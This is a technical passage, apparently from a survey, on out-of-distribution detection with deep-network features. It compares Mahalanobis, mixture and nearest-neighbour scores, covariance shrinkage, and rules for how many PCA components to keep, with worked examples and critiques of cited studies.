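Suppose n training vectors come from one Gaussian in m dimensions. Let ȳ be their mean and S their covariance, computed with the divisor n − 1. For a fresh vector y from the same Gaussian, y − ȳ has slightly more variance than y itself, by a factor of 1 + 1/n, because the estimated mean has an error of its own. Hotelling's formula gives the distribution of the resulting distance:

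(y − ȳ)ᵀS⁻¹(y − ȳ) = (1 + 1/n) × [m(n − 1)/(n − m)] × F,

where F is a random number from the F distribution with m and n − m degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is (n − m)/(n − m − 2), so

expected squared distance = (1 + 1/n) × m(n − 1)/(n − m − 2).

If the true mean and covariance were known, the expected squared Mahalanobis distance of a fresh ID input would equal the number of dimensions, m. When both are estimated from n = 1,000 training vectors, it is about 1,053 at 512 dimensions and about 68.5 at 64. The average over the training vectors is m(n − 1)/n for any sample, or 511.5 at 512 dimensions. At that dimension, fresh ID inputs therefore have about twice the average squared distance of the training data, and a threshold set on the training data would reject nearly all of them.

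The same reasoning shows how much a tied covariance helps, and what happens when classes differ in size.

| Covariance estimated from | Expected squared distance at 512 dimensions | At 64 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One class of 700 | 1,927 | 70.7 |
| One class of 1,000 | 1,053 | 68.5 |
| Ten classes of 1,000, tied | 540 | 64.5 |

At 512 dimensions, with a separate covariance for each class, ordinary inputs from a class with 700 examples score far higher than those from a class with 1,000. Reducing to 64 dimensions with PCA almost removes this bias. The figures assume Gaussian features and directions fixed in advance, so they are approximate when PCA chooses the directions from the same data.

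Error in the estimated covariance makes OOD inputs harder to detect because it increases the spread of scores relative to their mean. If it only doubled every score, AUROC would not change, and a threshold set on held-out ID data would correct for the doubling. At 512 dimensions, the standard deviation of a new ID input's score is 6.3% of the mean with a known covariance and 9.0% with one estimated from 1,000 vectors. A shift in the mean of the OOD inputs raises their expected score by nearly the same percentage in both cases, so the increase, measured in standard deviations, is about 30% smaller with the estimated covariance. At 64 dimensions, it is about 3% smaller.

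Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, found the same effect in simulations. With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training vectors, about what a large ResNet provides for one CIFAR-10 class, they concluded that OOD inputs go unnoticed unless their unsquared Mahalanobis distance exceeds about 62. With 20,000 vectors, the limit fell to about 50. Hotelling's formula gives distances of about 58 and 47 for fresh ID inputs in these two cases. In another 2,000-dimensional simulation, they fitted a tied covariance to two classes of 1,000 vectors each. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%, while a score based on the local density of neighbours stayed above 80%.

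Their tests on real networks are harder to explain by estimation error alone. They compared four distances to the class means, without PCA:

| AUROC, ID set against OOD set | Euclidean | Per-class variances, no correlations | Tied covariance | Separate covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 93.00% | 86.59% | 91.13% | 89.33% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 87.38% | 86.30% | 78.18% | 85.91% |
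| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 75.21% | 85.85% | 81.82% | 81.31% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 73.29% | 69.77% | 65.65% | 69.42% |

On the two near-OOD pairs, the tied covariance did worst, although it uses ten or a hundred times as many images as each separate covariance. If estimation error were the main problem, the tied covariance should have beaten the separate ones. Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance estimate, did best. The near-OOD images may have differed from the ID images in high-variance directions, which Mahalanobis distance downweights even with an accurate covariance estimate. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that no version is best everywhere.

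Detection also gets worse in higher dimensions when the covariance is known exactly. Morteza and Li simulated ten classes with variance 1 in every direction and orthogonal means at distance 10 from the origin, and centred the OOD inputs on the origin. The false positive rate rose as they increased the dimension from 100 to 1,000. At every dimension, an OOD input's expected squared distance to any class mean is 100 more than an ID input's to its own, but the standard deviation of the ID squared distance grows from 14 to 45. Their formal bounds concern the distance between the ID and OOD means, while their evidence on dimension is this simulation and an informal argument.

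PCA would work very well in that set-up. The nine leading components span the differences between the ten class means. Keeping only those nine preserves 90 of the 100 units of extra squared distance and cuts the standard deviation to 4.2. The simulation favours PCA, though, because the OOD inputs lie between the classes rather than along one of the 991 discarded directions.

### Shrinkage as an alternative to truncation

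Another way to stabilise a covariance estimate is shrinkage, which mixes it with a simpler matrix:

S_shrunk = (1 − α)S + α × (average eigenvalue of S) × I.

Shrinkage keeps the principal directions the same and moves each eigenvalue a fraction α of the way towards the average. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes the α that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. Izzo and colleagues apply shrinkage after PCA, with α fixed at 0.01.

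Shrinkage keeps every direction, but it can reduce the influence of low-variance directions almost as much as truncation does. In the earlier worked example, with eigenvalues 9, 1 and 0.01, point B deviated only in the third direction and scored 25, while A scored 8. With α = 0.01, the third eigenvalue rises from 0.01 to 0.043, and B's score drops to 5.8, below A's 7.9. With α = 0.1, B's score drops to 0.7. Large eigenvalues barely change in proportion, so shrinkage does little for an OOD signal that whitening has already given little weight. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), which uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage in a single-Gaussian detector, treats signals in high-variance directions as a test of what shrinkage can repair.

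The gains can be large when data are scarce. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) trained a text network with 768 features to classify chatbot requests from five examples of each kind. On one dataset, estimating the covariance from the 60 available examples gave an AUROC of 85.0%. Estimating it from about 30,000 examples, with the same network, raised the AUROC to 98.9%. The features already separated familiar from unfamiliar requests, so the lower score came from the poor covariance estimate.

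Shrinkage recovered much of that loss without extra data. With 15 examples from three kinds of request, α = 0.1 raised the AUROC from 71.4% to 94.9%, and setting all correlations to zero raised it to 94.8%. With 1,500 examples from 150 kinds of request, the raw and shrunk estimates both gave an AUROC of 96.1%. Talur and colleagues did not test PCA, but their results with the raw estimate show that reducing the number of directions is not enough in itself. Fifteen examples span at most 14 directions. The generalised inverse used in place of a true inverse ignores all the others, but it still divides by poorly estimated variances in the directions that remain.

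Linderman and colleagues shrink separate class covariances towards the tied one, using a Bayesian model that learns how strongly to pull the classes together, and score inputs relative to a broad background density. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class and 512 features, separate covariances raised near-OOD AUROC from 89.83% to 90.63%. On ImageNet-1K, with about 1,200 images per class and 768 features, they lowered it from 79.28% to 70.66%. Keeping only each class's variance along each direction gave 80.60%. When they varied the number of principal components on ImageNet, the full-covariance model stopped improving at 128. They suspected overfitting, since each class then has few images for the size of its covariance, and a prior poorly suited to high-dimensional covariances.

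### An early comparison of the three densities

Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison of class Gaussians with class mixtures in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*. They took the outputs of a network's last three layers or blocks, averaged neighbouring values to shorten them by a factor of four, and then ran PCA retaining 99.5% of the variance, which cut the feature length by up to 90%. They fitted three alternative models to each class, namely a Gaussian with tied covariance, a Gaussian with its own covariance, and a mixture with the number of components chosen by BIC. The score was the log-likelihood, so it included the log-determinants.

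Each cell below gives the AUROC in per cent for mixture / separate / tied. FashionMNIST contains clothing, EMNIST letters and LSUN scenes.

| ID set and network | OOD set | Outermost layer | One layer further in | Two layers further in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | FashionMNIST | 92.9 / 91.8 / 92.1 | 92.9 / 93.5 / 75.3 | 97.0 / 97.5 / 89.0 |
| MNIST, small network | EMNIST | 94.0 / 93.2 / 91.9 | 96.2 / 96.3 / 93.4 | 96.7 / 97.2 / 93.1 |
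| CIFAR-10, ResNet | SVHN | 94.2 / 93.1 / 90.0 | 94.3 / 94.3 / 92.3 | 94.2 / 94.3 / 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | LSUN | 78.2 / 80.8 / 79.8 | 75.3 / 82.9 / 84.3 | 75.7 / 82.9 / 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | SVHN | 76.7 / 75.2 / 77.2 | 85.2 / 84.7 / 73.3 | 78.1 / 78.1 / 51.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | LSUN | 69.5 / 69.9 / 64.8 | 94.8 / 95.2 / 95.4 | 78.2 / 78.2 / 74.8 |

Most of the benefit came from giving each class its own covariance, and it was larger further inside the network. Ahuja and colleagues expected this, because the usual argument for a tied covariance applies only to the final layer. Replacing each class's single Gaussian with a mixture added little. It clearly hurt the ResNet's detection of LSUN, where the mixture's AUROC in one inner block was nine points below the tied Gaussian's. The ResNet's figures for the two inner blocks are almost identical throughout, so they may amount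 to one result. In the DenseNet's innermost block, the mixture and the separate Gaussians have the same scores to the reported decimal place, as they would if BIC had chosen one component per class.

All of these densities used the same reduced features, and the study did not compare them with densities fitted to unreduced features, so it does not show whether PCA improved detection. Ahuja and colleagues do report that the reduction eased the numerical problems of fitting separate covariances. They also tested images altered to fool the classifier, but these attacks were made without knowledge of the detector, so success against them does not establish that the detector is secure.

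### How many parts modern embeddings need

Features from large pre-trained models may have simpler shapes. Chopin and Dahyot (2024), in *Performance of Gaussian Mixture Model Classifiers on Embedded Feature Spaces*, fitted one or two Gaussians per class to features from CLIP, which matches images with captions, and ImageBind, which also handles sound. One Gaussian per class was usually enough. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 85.7% with one and 85.6% with two, using full covariances and CLIP features reduced to 100 dimensions by a learned method. Chopin and Dahyot suggest that training on matched pairs already concentrates each class.

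A second Gaussian helped mainly when the covariance was too simple. With a single variance per Gaussian, it raised accuracy on a set of environmental sounds from 73% to 81% at 1,024 dimensions. But with a separate variance for each feature, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.6% to 73.1% on 32-dimensional ImageBind features.

They also replaced the learned reduction with PCA, using one Gaussian per class. On ImageNet, keeping 80% of the variance reduced CLIP's features from 768 dimensions to 221. With a separate variance for each feature, PCA raised accuracy from 80.1% to 81.4%. The full-covariance model had too many parameters to run on the original features, but reached 80.2% after PCA. With ImageBind features and a single variance per Gaussian, PCA lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 79.3%.

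These are classification results, and Chopin and Dahyot trained the Gaussians to tell classes apart rather than to match the density of the features. An OOD detector depends on the density far from every class, and a poor fit there may not reduce classification accuracy, because a classifier only has to pick the most likely class. The same limit applies to *LE-GDA* (Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues, 2026), which classified images using CLIP features from at most 16 labelled images per class. Combining several of CLIP's layers improved accuracy. Giving each class a richer structure within one layer did not reproduce the gain, though sixteen images are hardly enough to fit several parts per class.

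*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), a benchmark of networks that predict the properties of materials, tests detection directly. It fits Gaussian mixtures to unreduced features with 64 to 256 dimensions, using BIC to select the number of mixture components, K, between 1 and 128. The average AUROC was 51.3%, against 51.2% for a single Gaussian on features with the largest values capped. The best of the 15 detectors reached only 53.1%. Even a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples averaged 54.3%, so in many of these settings the features held little information that any choice of K could have recovered.

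## Nearest-neighbour distances after PCA

A nearest-neighbour (kNN) score does not require estimating means or covariances, so it avoids the estimation error that affects high-dimensional Gaussians. The detector stores the training features and searches them for every new input. PCA reduces the storage and speeds up the search, but it is less clear that PCA makes the distances better at separating ID from OOD inputs.

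### Computing the score

Sun and colleagues normalise every feature vector to length one and store the N training vectors. The OOD score of a new input is rₖ, the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest stored vector. A detector with PCA centres and projects the training vectors before storing them, and does the same to each new input's vector before the search.

On an ImageNet network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, Sun and colleagues found that normalising feature vectors to unit length lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points. ID feature vectors tend to be longer than OOD ones, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose an ID input and its k-th neighbour both have length 10 and are 60° apart, so the distance between them is 10. An OOD input of length 5 that is 70° away from its own k-th neighbour,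 also of length 10, is at distance 9.5, so it appears more in-distribution than the ID input. After normalising, the distances are 1.00 for the ID input and 1.15 for the OOD input.

*Catalyst* (2026) uses the average of the k smallest distances as its kNN score. Sun and colleagues found that this average performs about as well as the k-th distance alone. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses cosine distance, which gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance for normalised vectors.

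### From distance to density

Draw a ball around a new input y that just reaches its k-th neighbour. The ball holds k of the N stored vectors, so it contains roughly a share k/N of the ID probability. Dividing that share by the ball's volume estimates the density at y:

p̂(y) = (k/N) / (Vₘ × rₖᵐ), with Vₘ = π^(m/2) / Γ(m/2 + 1).

Here Vₘ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry proposed this estimator in 1965, according to *Model selection of stochastic simulation algorithm based on generalized divergence measures* (2014). With 1,000 stored vectors in two dimensions, k = 10 and r₁₀ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.01/0.0314 = 0.32. Doubling r₁₀ would divide the estimate by four.

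For a fixed k, N and m, only rₖ differs between inputs, so ranking inputs by distance is equivalent to ranking them by estimated density and doesn't require computing the volume. Normalised vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which lowers the exponent by one but doesn't change the ranking. Sun and colleagues use this equivalence to show that thresholding rₖ gives the best possible decision for the estimated density if OOD inputs are spread evenly outside the dense ID region.

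The estimate has two sources of error. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, prove that for a density that changes gradually and stays above some positive minimum on a bounded region, the expected total error is at most a constant times

(k/N)^(1/m) + 1/√k.

The first term arises because the estimator averages the density over the whole ball, and a ball that holds a share k/N of the data has a radius of the order of (k/N)^(1/m). The second term is the random error from counting only k points. Raising k reduces the counting error but enlarges the ball. The two terms balance when k is proportional to N^(2/(m+2)), and the error then shrinks as N^(−1/(m+2)). Zhao and Lai also prove that no other estimator has a faster rate for densities of this kind.

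The next table evaluates these formulas for 50,000 stored vectors with all constants set to one, so only the trend is meaningful.

| Dimensions m | Balancing k | Error, N^(−1/(m+2)) | Increase in N that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 224 | 0.07 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 6 | 0.41 | 4,096-fold |
| 64 | 1.4 | 0.85 | 7 × 10¹⁹-fold |
| 512 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 5 × 10¹⁵⁴-fold |

Network features do not fill their space, and the convergence rate for such data depends on the intrinsic dimension. If they did fill it, cutting 512 dimensions to 64 would hardly help, because density estimation is infeasible at both sizes. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) proves the dependence on intrinsic dimension for regression, which means predicting a number from the neighbours' values. *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN* (2017) covers a problem closer to OOD detection,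 finding the region where the density exceeds a threshold. For data on a curved surface, the best k for that problem follows the formula above with the surface's dimension in place of m.

The same work uses a simple local estimate of that dimension, log 2 / log(r₂ₖ/rₖ). If an input's 50th neighbour is at distance 0.50 and its 100th at 0.55, the estimate is about 7, regardless of how many features the network computes. If the features lie on a seven-dimensional surface and PCA preserves that surface, the rate is the same before and after the reduction, so any gain in accuracy must come from something else, such as removing noise that scatters the vectors around the surface.

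An OOD detector also uses the density estimate where it is least accurate. Zhao and Lai show that the total error of the plain estimator is infinite for a density with tails, such as a Gaussian. Far from the data, every stored vector is at a similar distance, so the estimated density falls only as a power of that distance, much more slowly than the true density. This affects the ranking less than the density values, because an input that moves away from all the stored vectors still gets a higher score.

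### Choosing the neighbour rank

With a small k, a few odd training images can make the region around them look familiar, while a large k makes the score less sensitive to small clusters. If a class has fewer than k training images, the k nearest neighbours of even a typical member must include images from other classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so this would happen to every input at k = 1,000.

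Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry had suggested the square root of N, which gives 224 for the two CIFAR sets and about 1,100 for ImageNet. When Sun and colleagues stored only 1% of the ImageNet vectors, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10, because the density formula depends on k/N and k must shrink in proportion to N to keep the ball about the same size.

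A single k may not suit every part of the feature space. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a method that picks k separately for each point, using the largest neighbourhood in which a statistical test detects no change in density. The balancing k also rises as m falls, unless the intrinsic dimension was already low, so k should be tuned separately for full and reduced features before comparing them. Otherwise, a difference in their results may come from k.

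### Memory and search time

An exhaustive search compares the new input with every stored vector, so memory and computation grow in proportion to N × m. The figures below assume four bytes per number.

| Stored training set | Memory, full length | Memory, m = 64 | Multiplications per input, full length | Multiplications per input, m = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 vectors of 512 | 102 MB | 13 MB | 26 million | 3.2 million |
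| ImageNet, 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 | 9.8 GB | 0.3 GB | 2.5 billion | 77 million |

PCA adds the cost of projecting each new input, but for ImageNet this is only about 130,000 multiplications.

On a GPU, the full search can already be fast enough. In the ImageNet tests of Sun and colleagues, the network and its simplest score together took 7.04 milliseconds per image. The total was 10.31 milliseconds with kNN on all the stored vectors and 35.83 with the Mahalanobis score. Storing only a random 1% of the vectors cut the kNN total to 7.04 milliseconds and barely changed the average FPR95, which went from 54.68% to 54.32%. Storing fewer vectors saved more memory than cutting 2,048 features to 64 would have, with no loss of accuracy, and the two methods can be combined.

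Nearest-neighbour search is more of a burden on a robot. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates several failure detectors on a vision-language-action model with 6,144 features. This kind of robot policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The distance-based detectors score how much closer the current features are to those of failed runs than to those of successful ones, so unlike a pure OOD score they need examples of failure. One of them, PCA-KMeans, applies PCA and then k-means clustering.

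| Detector | Memory | Time per step, GPU | Time per step, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean kNN, full features | 3,056 MB | 13.19 ms | 368.83 ms |
| Mahalanobis, full features | 302 MB | 0.41 ms | 5.37 ms |
| PCA-KMeans | 1.6 MB | 0.12 ms | 0.055 ms |

The robot takes a new decision every 400 milliseconds, so on a CPU the full search would use up nearly all the time available.

Podolinsky and colleagues found that PCA-KMeans was much less accurate than full-feature kNN on tasks from the training set. They measured the share of failures caught before they happen, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. kNN scored higher in all six settings, for example 73.1% against 35.7% in one simulation. On new tasks, each method won three of the six, but most of those scores were between 8% and 29%, and random alarms would score around 20%, so the even split is weak evidence about which method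 is better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of PCA, because clustering discards detail that PCA alone would keep. In the real-robot tests of *SAFE* (2025), an earlier study of the same problem, full-feature Euclidean kNN was the best of the existing methods, which again included PCA-KMeans.

### Learning the relevant dimensions during training

PCA selects directions by variance after the network is trained. Subspace Nearest Neighbor, a method from Ghosal and colleagues, instead makes the network concentrate each class on a few features during training.

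An ordinary output layer multiplies each feature by a weight for the class and adds up all the products. During training, Subspace Nearest Neighbor adds up only the s largest. If the products for one class are 3, 1, −2 and 0.5 and s is 2, the class output is 4 instead of 2.5. The selected features can differ between classes and between images, and the rest of training is unchanged. The method changes the features the network learns, but the detector still computes the standard kNN score on full-length normalised feature vectors at test time, so the search is no faster.

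The method lowered average FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the ID set, from 47.21% to 31.25% on a DenseNet with 342 features and from 53.05% to 46.01% on a ResNet-50. Classification accuracy rose slightly on both. FPR95 also fell from 58.34% to 50.10% with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as near-OOD. The DenseNet did best when a quarter of the features counted towards each class. Detection was worse with only a twentieth, but still better than plain kNN.

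Selecting features at random during training, instead of those with the largest products, gave an FPR95 of 42.21% on the DenseNet. Random selection achieved about a third of the improvement, and the rest depended on which features the network used. Selecting those with the smallest products raised FPR95 to 63.96%, well above that of plain kNN.

Ghosal and colleagues use Zhao and Lai's error bound to justify the method. They argue that reducing the number of dimensions makes the density estimate more accurate, until so few remain that ID and OOD inputs overlap. The bound doesn't directly explain their results, because the test-time search still covers all 342 features. If the method lowers the effective dimension, it does so by changing how the features are distributed. Ghosal and colleagues report no comparison with PCA on an ordinary network, which would show whether retraining is worthwhile.

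### Mixture and nearest-neighbour scores on a robot

The robot detector of Izzo and colleagues allows a comparison of a mixture score and a kNN score on the same 64 PCA components. Their policy, SmolVLA, is a small vision-language-action model. The mixture score is the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any of the mixture's three parts, and the kNN score uses only the nearest stored vector (1-NN). They chose k = 1 because averaging over several neighbours could smooth out subtle anomalies. The 1-NN score used only vision features, because the training instructions repeat so often that their text features nearly coincide, so a slight change of wording looks like a large departure.

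A small network, here called the router, used the scores to choose whether the robot should act at once, think first or abstain. To think first, the model described the scene and listed subgoals, which it added to the instruction. The test data for the three choices were, respectively, simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, altered versions of these tasks from LIBERO-PRO, and recordings of the same type of robot arm in unrelated settings.

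Izzo and colleagues measured the router by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for its three decisions. A decision's F1 combines the share of its predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the router finds. On vision features, the mixture reached 84.34% and 1-NN 73.90%. A mixture on text features alone reached 54.76% and never correctly chose "think". In the first version of the paper, Izzo and colleagues concluded that adding text to vision hurts performance, since a router with all the scores reached only 71.41%. The revised version weakens that conclusion, because a mixture on the fused image and text features reached 85.79%, slightly more than vision alone.

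The revision also includes routers that take features as input instead of scores. One trained on the PCA features reached 65.47%, against 62.34% for one trained on the raw features. PCA alone improved the router's result by about three points, far less than the gap between either router and the mixture on vision features.

Izzo and colleagues also varied the amount of training data from 64 to 15,885 samples. The router on raw features stayed near 60% throughout. The vision mixture performed poorly with 64 samples, but was 15% ahead of the raw-feature router with fewer than 1,000 and levelled off at about 5% of the data. The 1-NN score also degraded badly at 64 samples, where the nearest stored vector is often far away even for a familiar scene. PCA fitted to only those 64 vectors would find at most 63 directions, and a three-part mixture would depend heavily on shrinkage. With 64 samples,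 the combination of mixtures on vision, text and fused features was the most robust.

In the first version's simulations, the vision mixture abstained in 227 of the 240 episodes with the two most disruptive kinds of alteration. Without the detector, the policy succeeded in 2 of the 240. On the unaltered tasks, the mixture abstained in 17 of 120 episodes, and Izzo and colleagues count all 17 as prevented failures. Some of them might have succeeded, since the policy alone succeeded in 75% of the 120. Overall success on the unaltered tasks still rose to 79%, partly because thinking first made some runs succeed that would otherwise have failed.

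None of this shows that PCA improved the density scores, because Izzo and colleagues did not fit a mixture to the unreduced features. A three-component mixture with full covariances would have needed about 888,000 parameters for the 768 vision features, instead of 6,434 after PCA, but shrinkage would have made the fit possible. The revised version adds a second robot policy but still doesn't compare mixtures with and without PCA.

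The ten-point lead of the mixture over 1-NN is also hard to interpret. The Mahalanobis distance whitens the 64 components within each mixture part, while the 1-NN distance leaves them at their original scale. The mixture may have scored higher because of this rescaling and not because it models the density better. A 1-NN search on whitened components would have helped separate the two explanations.

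The router also complicates the comparison because it learned from labelled examples of what the robot could not do. In the first version, the labels came from the source of each recording, and blends of ID and OOD feature vectors represented the intermediate cases. In the revision, the labels came from the outcomes of robot runs. The two scores might rank differently in a detector whose threshold is set using only ID data.

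## Choosing how many components to keep

The robot detector keeps enough components to preserve 95% of the variance, which comes to 64. Other detectors preserve 99.5% of the variance, keep a round number of components such as 128, or keep one fewer than the number of classes. These rules can select very different numbers of components for the same features. This section compares them on an example with eight components whose eigenvalues are 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The eigenvalues add up to 100, so each one is also a percentage of the total variance.

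### A fixed share of the variance

A common rule is to add up the eigenvalues from the largest down and stop once the explained variance reaches a set share. The running totals in the example are 50, 75, 87, 93, 96, 98, 99 and 100, so a 95% rule keeps five components, a 99% rule seven and a 99.5% rule all eight. The count can change when a total exactly equals the threshold. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a standard Python library, the explained variance must be greater than the stated share. Seven components explain exactly 99%, so on that reading the 99% rule keeps eight.

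Keeping a fixed share of the variance assumes that low-variance directions contain mostly noise or redundancy. In *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022) applied a 99.5% rule to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. At the outermost layer, it reduced 512 features to 29 dimensions, which they interpreted as holding 99.5% of the information. But the rule doesn't guarantee a large reduction. At two layers further inside the network, it kept 239 of 256 dimensions and 463 of 512.

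The training vectors at the outermost layer had 512 features but spanned only 85 dimensions. Their covariance therefore has no inverse, so a Mahalanobis score needs truncation, shrinkage or a generalised inverse. This is a reason to drop the 427 directions with no variance, but not the other 56 that the 99.5% rule removed.

Equating variance with information makes sense for reconstructing ID features but less sense for computing a Mahalanobis score. In the example, the three components that the 95% rule drops hold 4% of the variance but contribute three-eighths of the average squared Mahalanobis distance of ID inputs.

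The rule can also keep a lot of noise. Suppose the example had another 92 directions of pure noise, each with variance 0.5. The total variance would rise to 146, and a 95% rule would keep 86 components, 78 of them noise. Each noise direction has little variance, but all 92 together account for almost a third of the total.

### ReMaD

ReMaD, the truncated within-class score that Bolluyt and Comaniciu released in October 2026, adapts the share to the shape of the spectrum. It requires no further training of the image model, no OOD examples and no search over settings. The steps are:

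1. Run the labelled training images through the model once, and compute the class means and the tied within-class covariance.
2. Find the eigenvalues of that covariance, and count how many components are needed to reach 95% of its variance.
3. Compare the last eigenvalue counted with the largest. If it is below 1% of the largest, raise the share to 99%. Otherwise keep 95%.
4. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean over the retained components only. The smallest distance is the OOD score, and the class it belongs to is the predicted label.

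Bolluyt and Comaniciu reason that if the eigenvalues are still sizeable once the components explain 95% of the variance, the spectrum has a thick tail, and continuing to 99% would add many noisy directions. In the example, the fifth component reaches 95%, and its eigenvalue of 3 is 6% of the largest. If these eigenvalues came from a within-class covariance, ReMaD would therefore keep five components.

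The tests used the image encoders of three CLIP-type models. The ID sets were ImageNet-1K, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MIDOG, which has three classes of breast-cancer tissue images. MIDOG was chosen as a task the models had not learned. When they matched its images to written class names, their accuracy was only 22% to 31%. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent, first for the full Mahalanobis distance and then for ReMaD.

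| ID set and OOD group | OpenAI CLIP | SigLIP2 | MetaCLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, near | 64.02 → 65.75 | 70.55 → 73.62 | 73.93 → 75.94 |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 77.35 → 82.49 | 85.57 → 90.51 | 82.83 → 90.64 |
| CIFAR-10, near | 91.44 → 92.09 | 92.87 → 93.16 | 92.26 → 93.20 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 99.65 → 99.72 | 99.24 → 99.39 | 99.75 → 99.94 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 85.91 → 86.68 | 86.74 → 87.37 | 84.02 → 84.80 |
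| CIFAR-100, far | 98.60 → 98.29 | 95.44 → 95.60 | 99.49 → 99.74 |
| MIDOG, near | 88.12 → 88.72 | 80.75 → 81.77 | 87.80 → 88.09 |
| MIDOG, far | 99.96 → 100.00 | 99.42 → 99.62 | 100.00 → 100.00 |

ReMaD beat both baselines (Euclidean distance and full Mahalanobis distance) in 22 of the 24 averages. It did slightly worse on CIFAR-100 far-OOD with OpenAI CLIP and tied at 100% on MIDOG. On FPR95, it was better in 20 of 24 and worse in three.

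The gains were large only on ImageNet, where far-OOD AUROC rose by 5 to 8 points (from 77.4% to 82.5% for OpenAI CLIP). Elsewhere they were about one point or less. This fits poorly with the method's motivation, which is that an unfamiliar, narrow task uses only a small part of the feature space. MIDOG is the narrowest and least familiar of the four tasks, yet its near-OOD scores rose by at most 1.02 points, even though they had plenty of room to improve.

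Bolluyt and Comaniciu describe the method as free of tuning, but they set the constants 95%, 99% and 1% by hand. The 1% test can also contradict its own rationale. With 512 eigenvalues proportional to 1/i, which decay slowly, reaching 95% of the variance takes 364 components. The 364th eigenvalue is 0.3% of the largest, so the tail is classed as thin and ReMaD keeps 479 components. If each eigenvalue is instead half the one before, five components reach 95%. The fifth eigenvalue is still 6% of the first, so the tail is classed as thick and ReMaD keeps only five components, although this tail decays far faster.

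Truncation helped these models, but the results don't show that switching between a 95% and a 99% rule is worthwhile, because neither rule was tested on its own. Shrinkage would also have been a natural baseline.

### A fixed number, or one fewer than the number of classes

A fixed number of components makes memory and search time predictable. Lakkapragada and colleagues use values such as 128, 512 and 1,024, depending on the score and the ID set, and give no rule for choosing them. But a fixed number doesn't adapt to the features. In the network layers that Ndiour and colleagues studied, 64 components would be more than enough to retain 99.5% of the variance at the outermost layer, but far too few at the two inner layers.

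The number of classes, K, can guide the choice of m. The differences between K class means span at most K − 1 dimensions, so the rule is to set m = K − 1. With three classes, this keeps two of the eight components in the example. For Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 network, the rule gives nine components, which were enough for classification.

PCA doesn't always place the class differences in the leading components, so keeping K − 1 components for K classes can miss them. The rule also works poorly when K is very small or very large. It keeps only one component for two classes, and it requires 999 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, more than the number of features in many networks. *WDiscOOD* (2023) avoids the first problem by using linear discriminant analysis on whitened features to find the directions that separate the classes. It also uses the remaining directions, which describe what the ID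 classes have in common, as a further constraint on ID inputs, so it doesn't assume that the directions useful for classification are sufficient for detection.

### Separating signal from noise

Some rules estimate the largest eigenvalue that pure noise could produce and keep only the components whose eigenvalues exceed it. Noise eigenvalues estimated from a finite sample are unequal even when the true ones are equal. For N vectors of d independent features with variance 1, the largest estimated eigenvalue approaches (1 + √(d/N))² when d and N are both large. With 512 features and 1,000 vectors, it is about 2.94, so sampling alone could produce a component with almost three times the average variance.

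Parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, finds this level by simulation. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) calls it by far the most popular such method. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe the usual version:

1. Centre the N × d table of training features.
2. Shuffle each column separately. Every feature keeps its own variance, but the correlations between features disappear.
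3. Repeat the shuffling, 19 times by default, and compute the singular values of each shuffled table. Squared and divided by N, a singular value gives the corresponding eigenvalue.
4. Keep the first component if its singular value exceeds the largest first singular value from the shuffled tables. Compare the second component with the shuffled second values, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

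The number of components that parallel analysis keeps depends on the variances of the original features as well as the eigenvalues. If the eight components in the example come from eight features that each have variance 12.5, and there are many training vectors, the shuffled eigenvalues all lie close to 12.5 and parallel analysis keeps two components. If the eight features were instead uncorrelated, with variances of 50, 25, 12 and so on, shuffling would leave the eigenvalues almost unchanged, and parallel analysis would give no basis for keeping any components.

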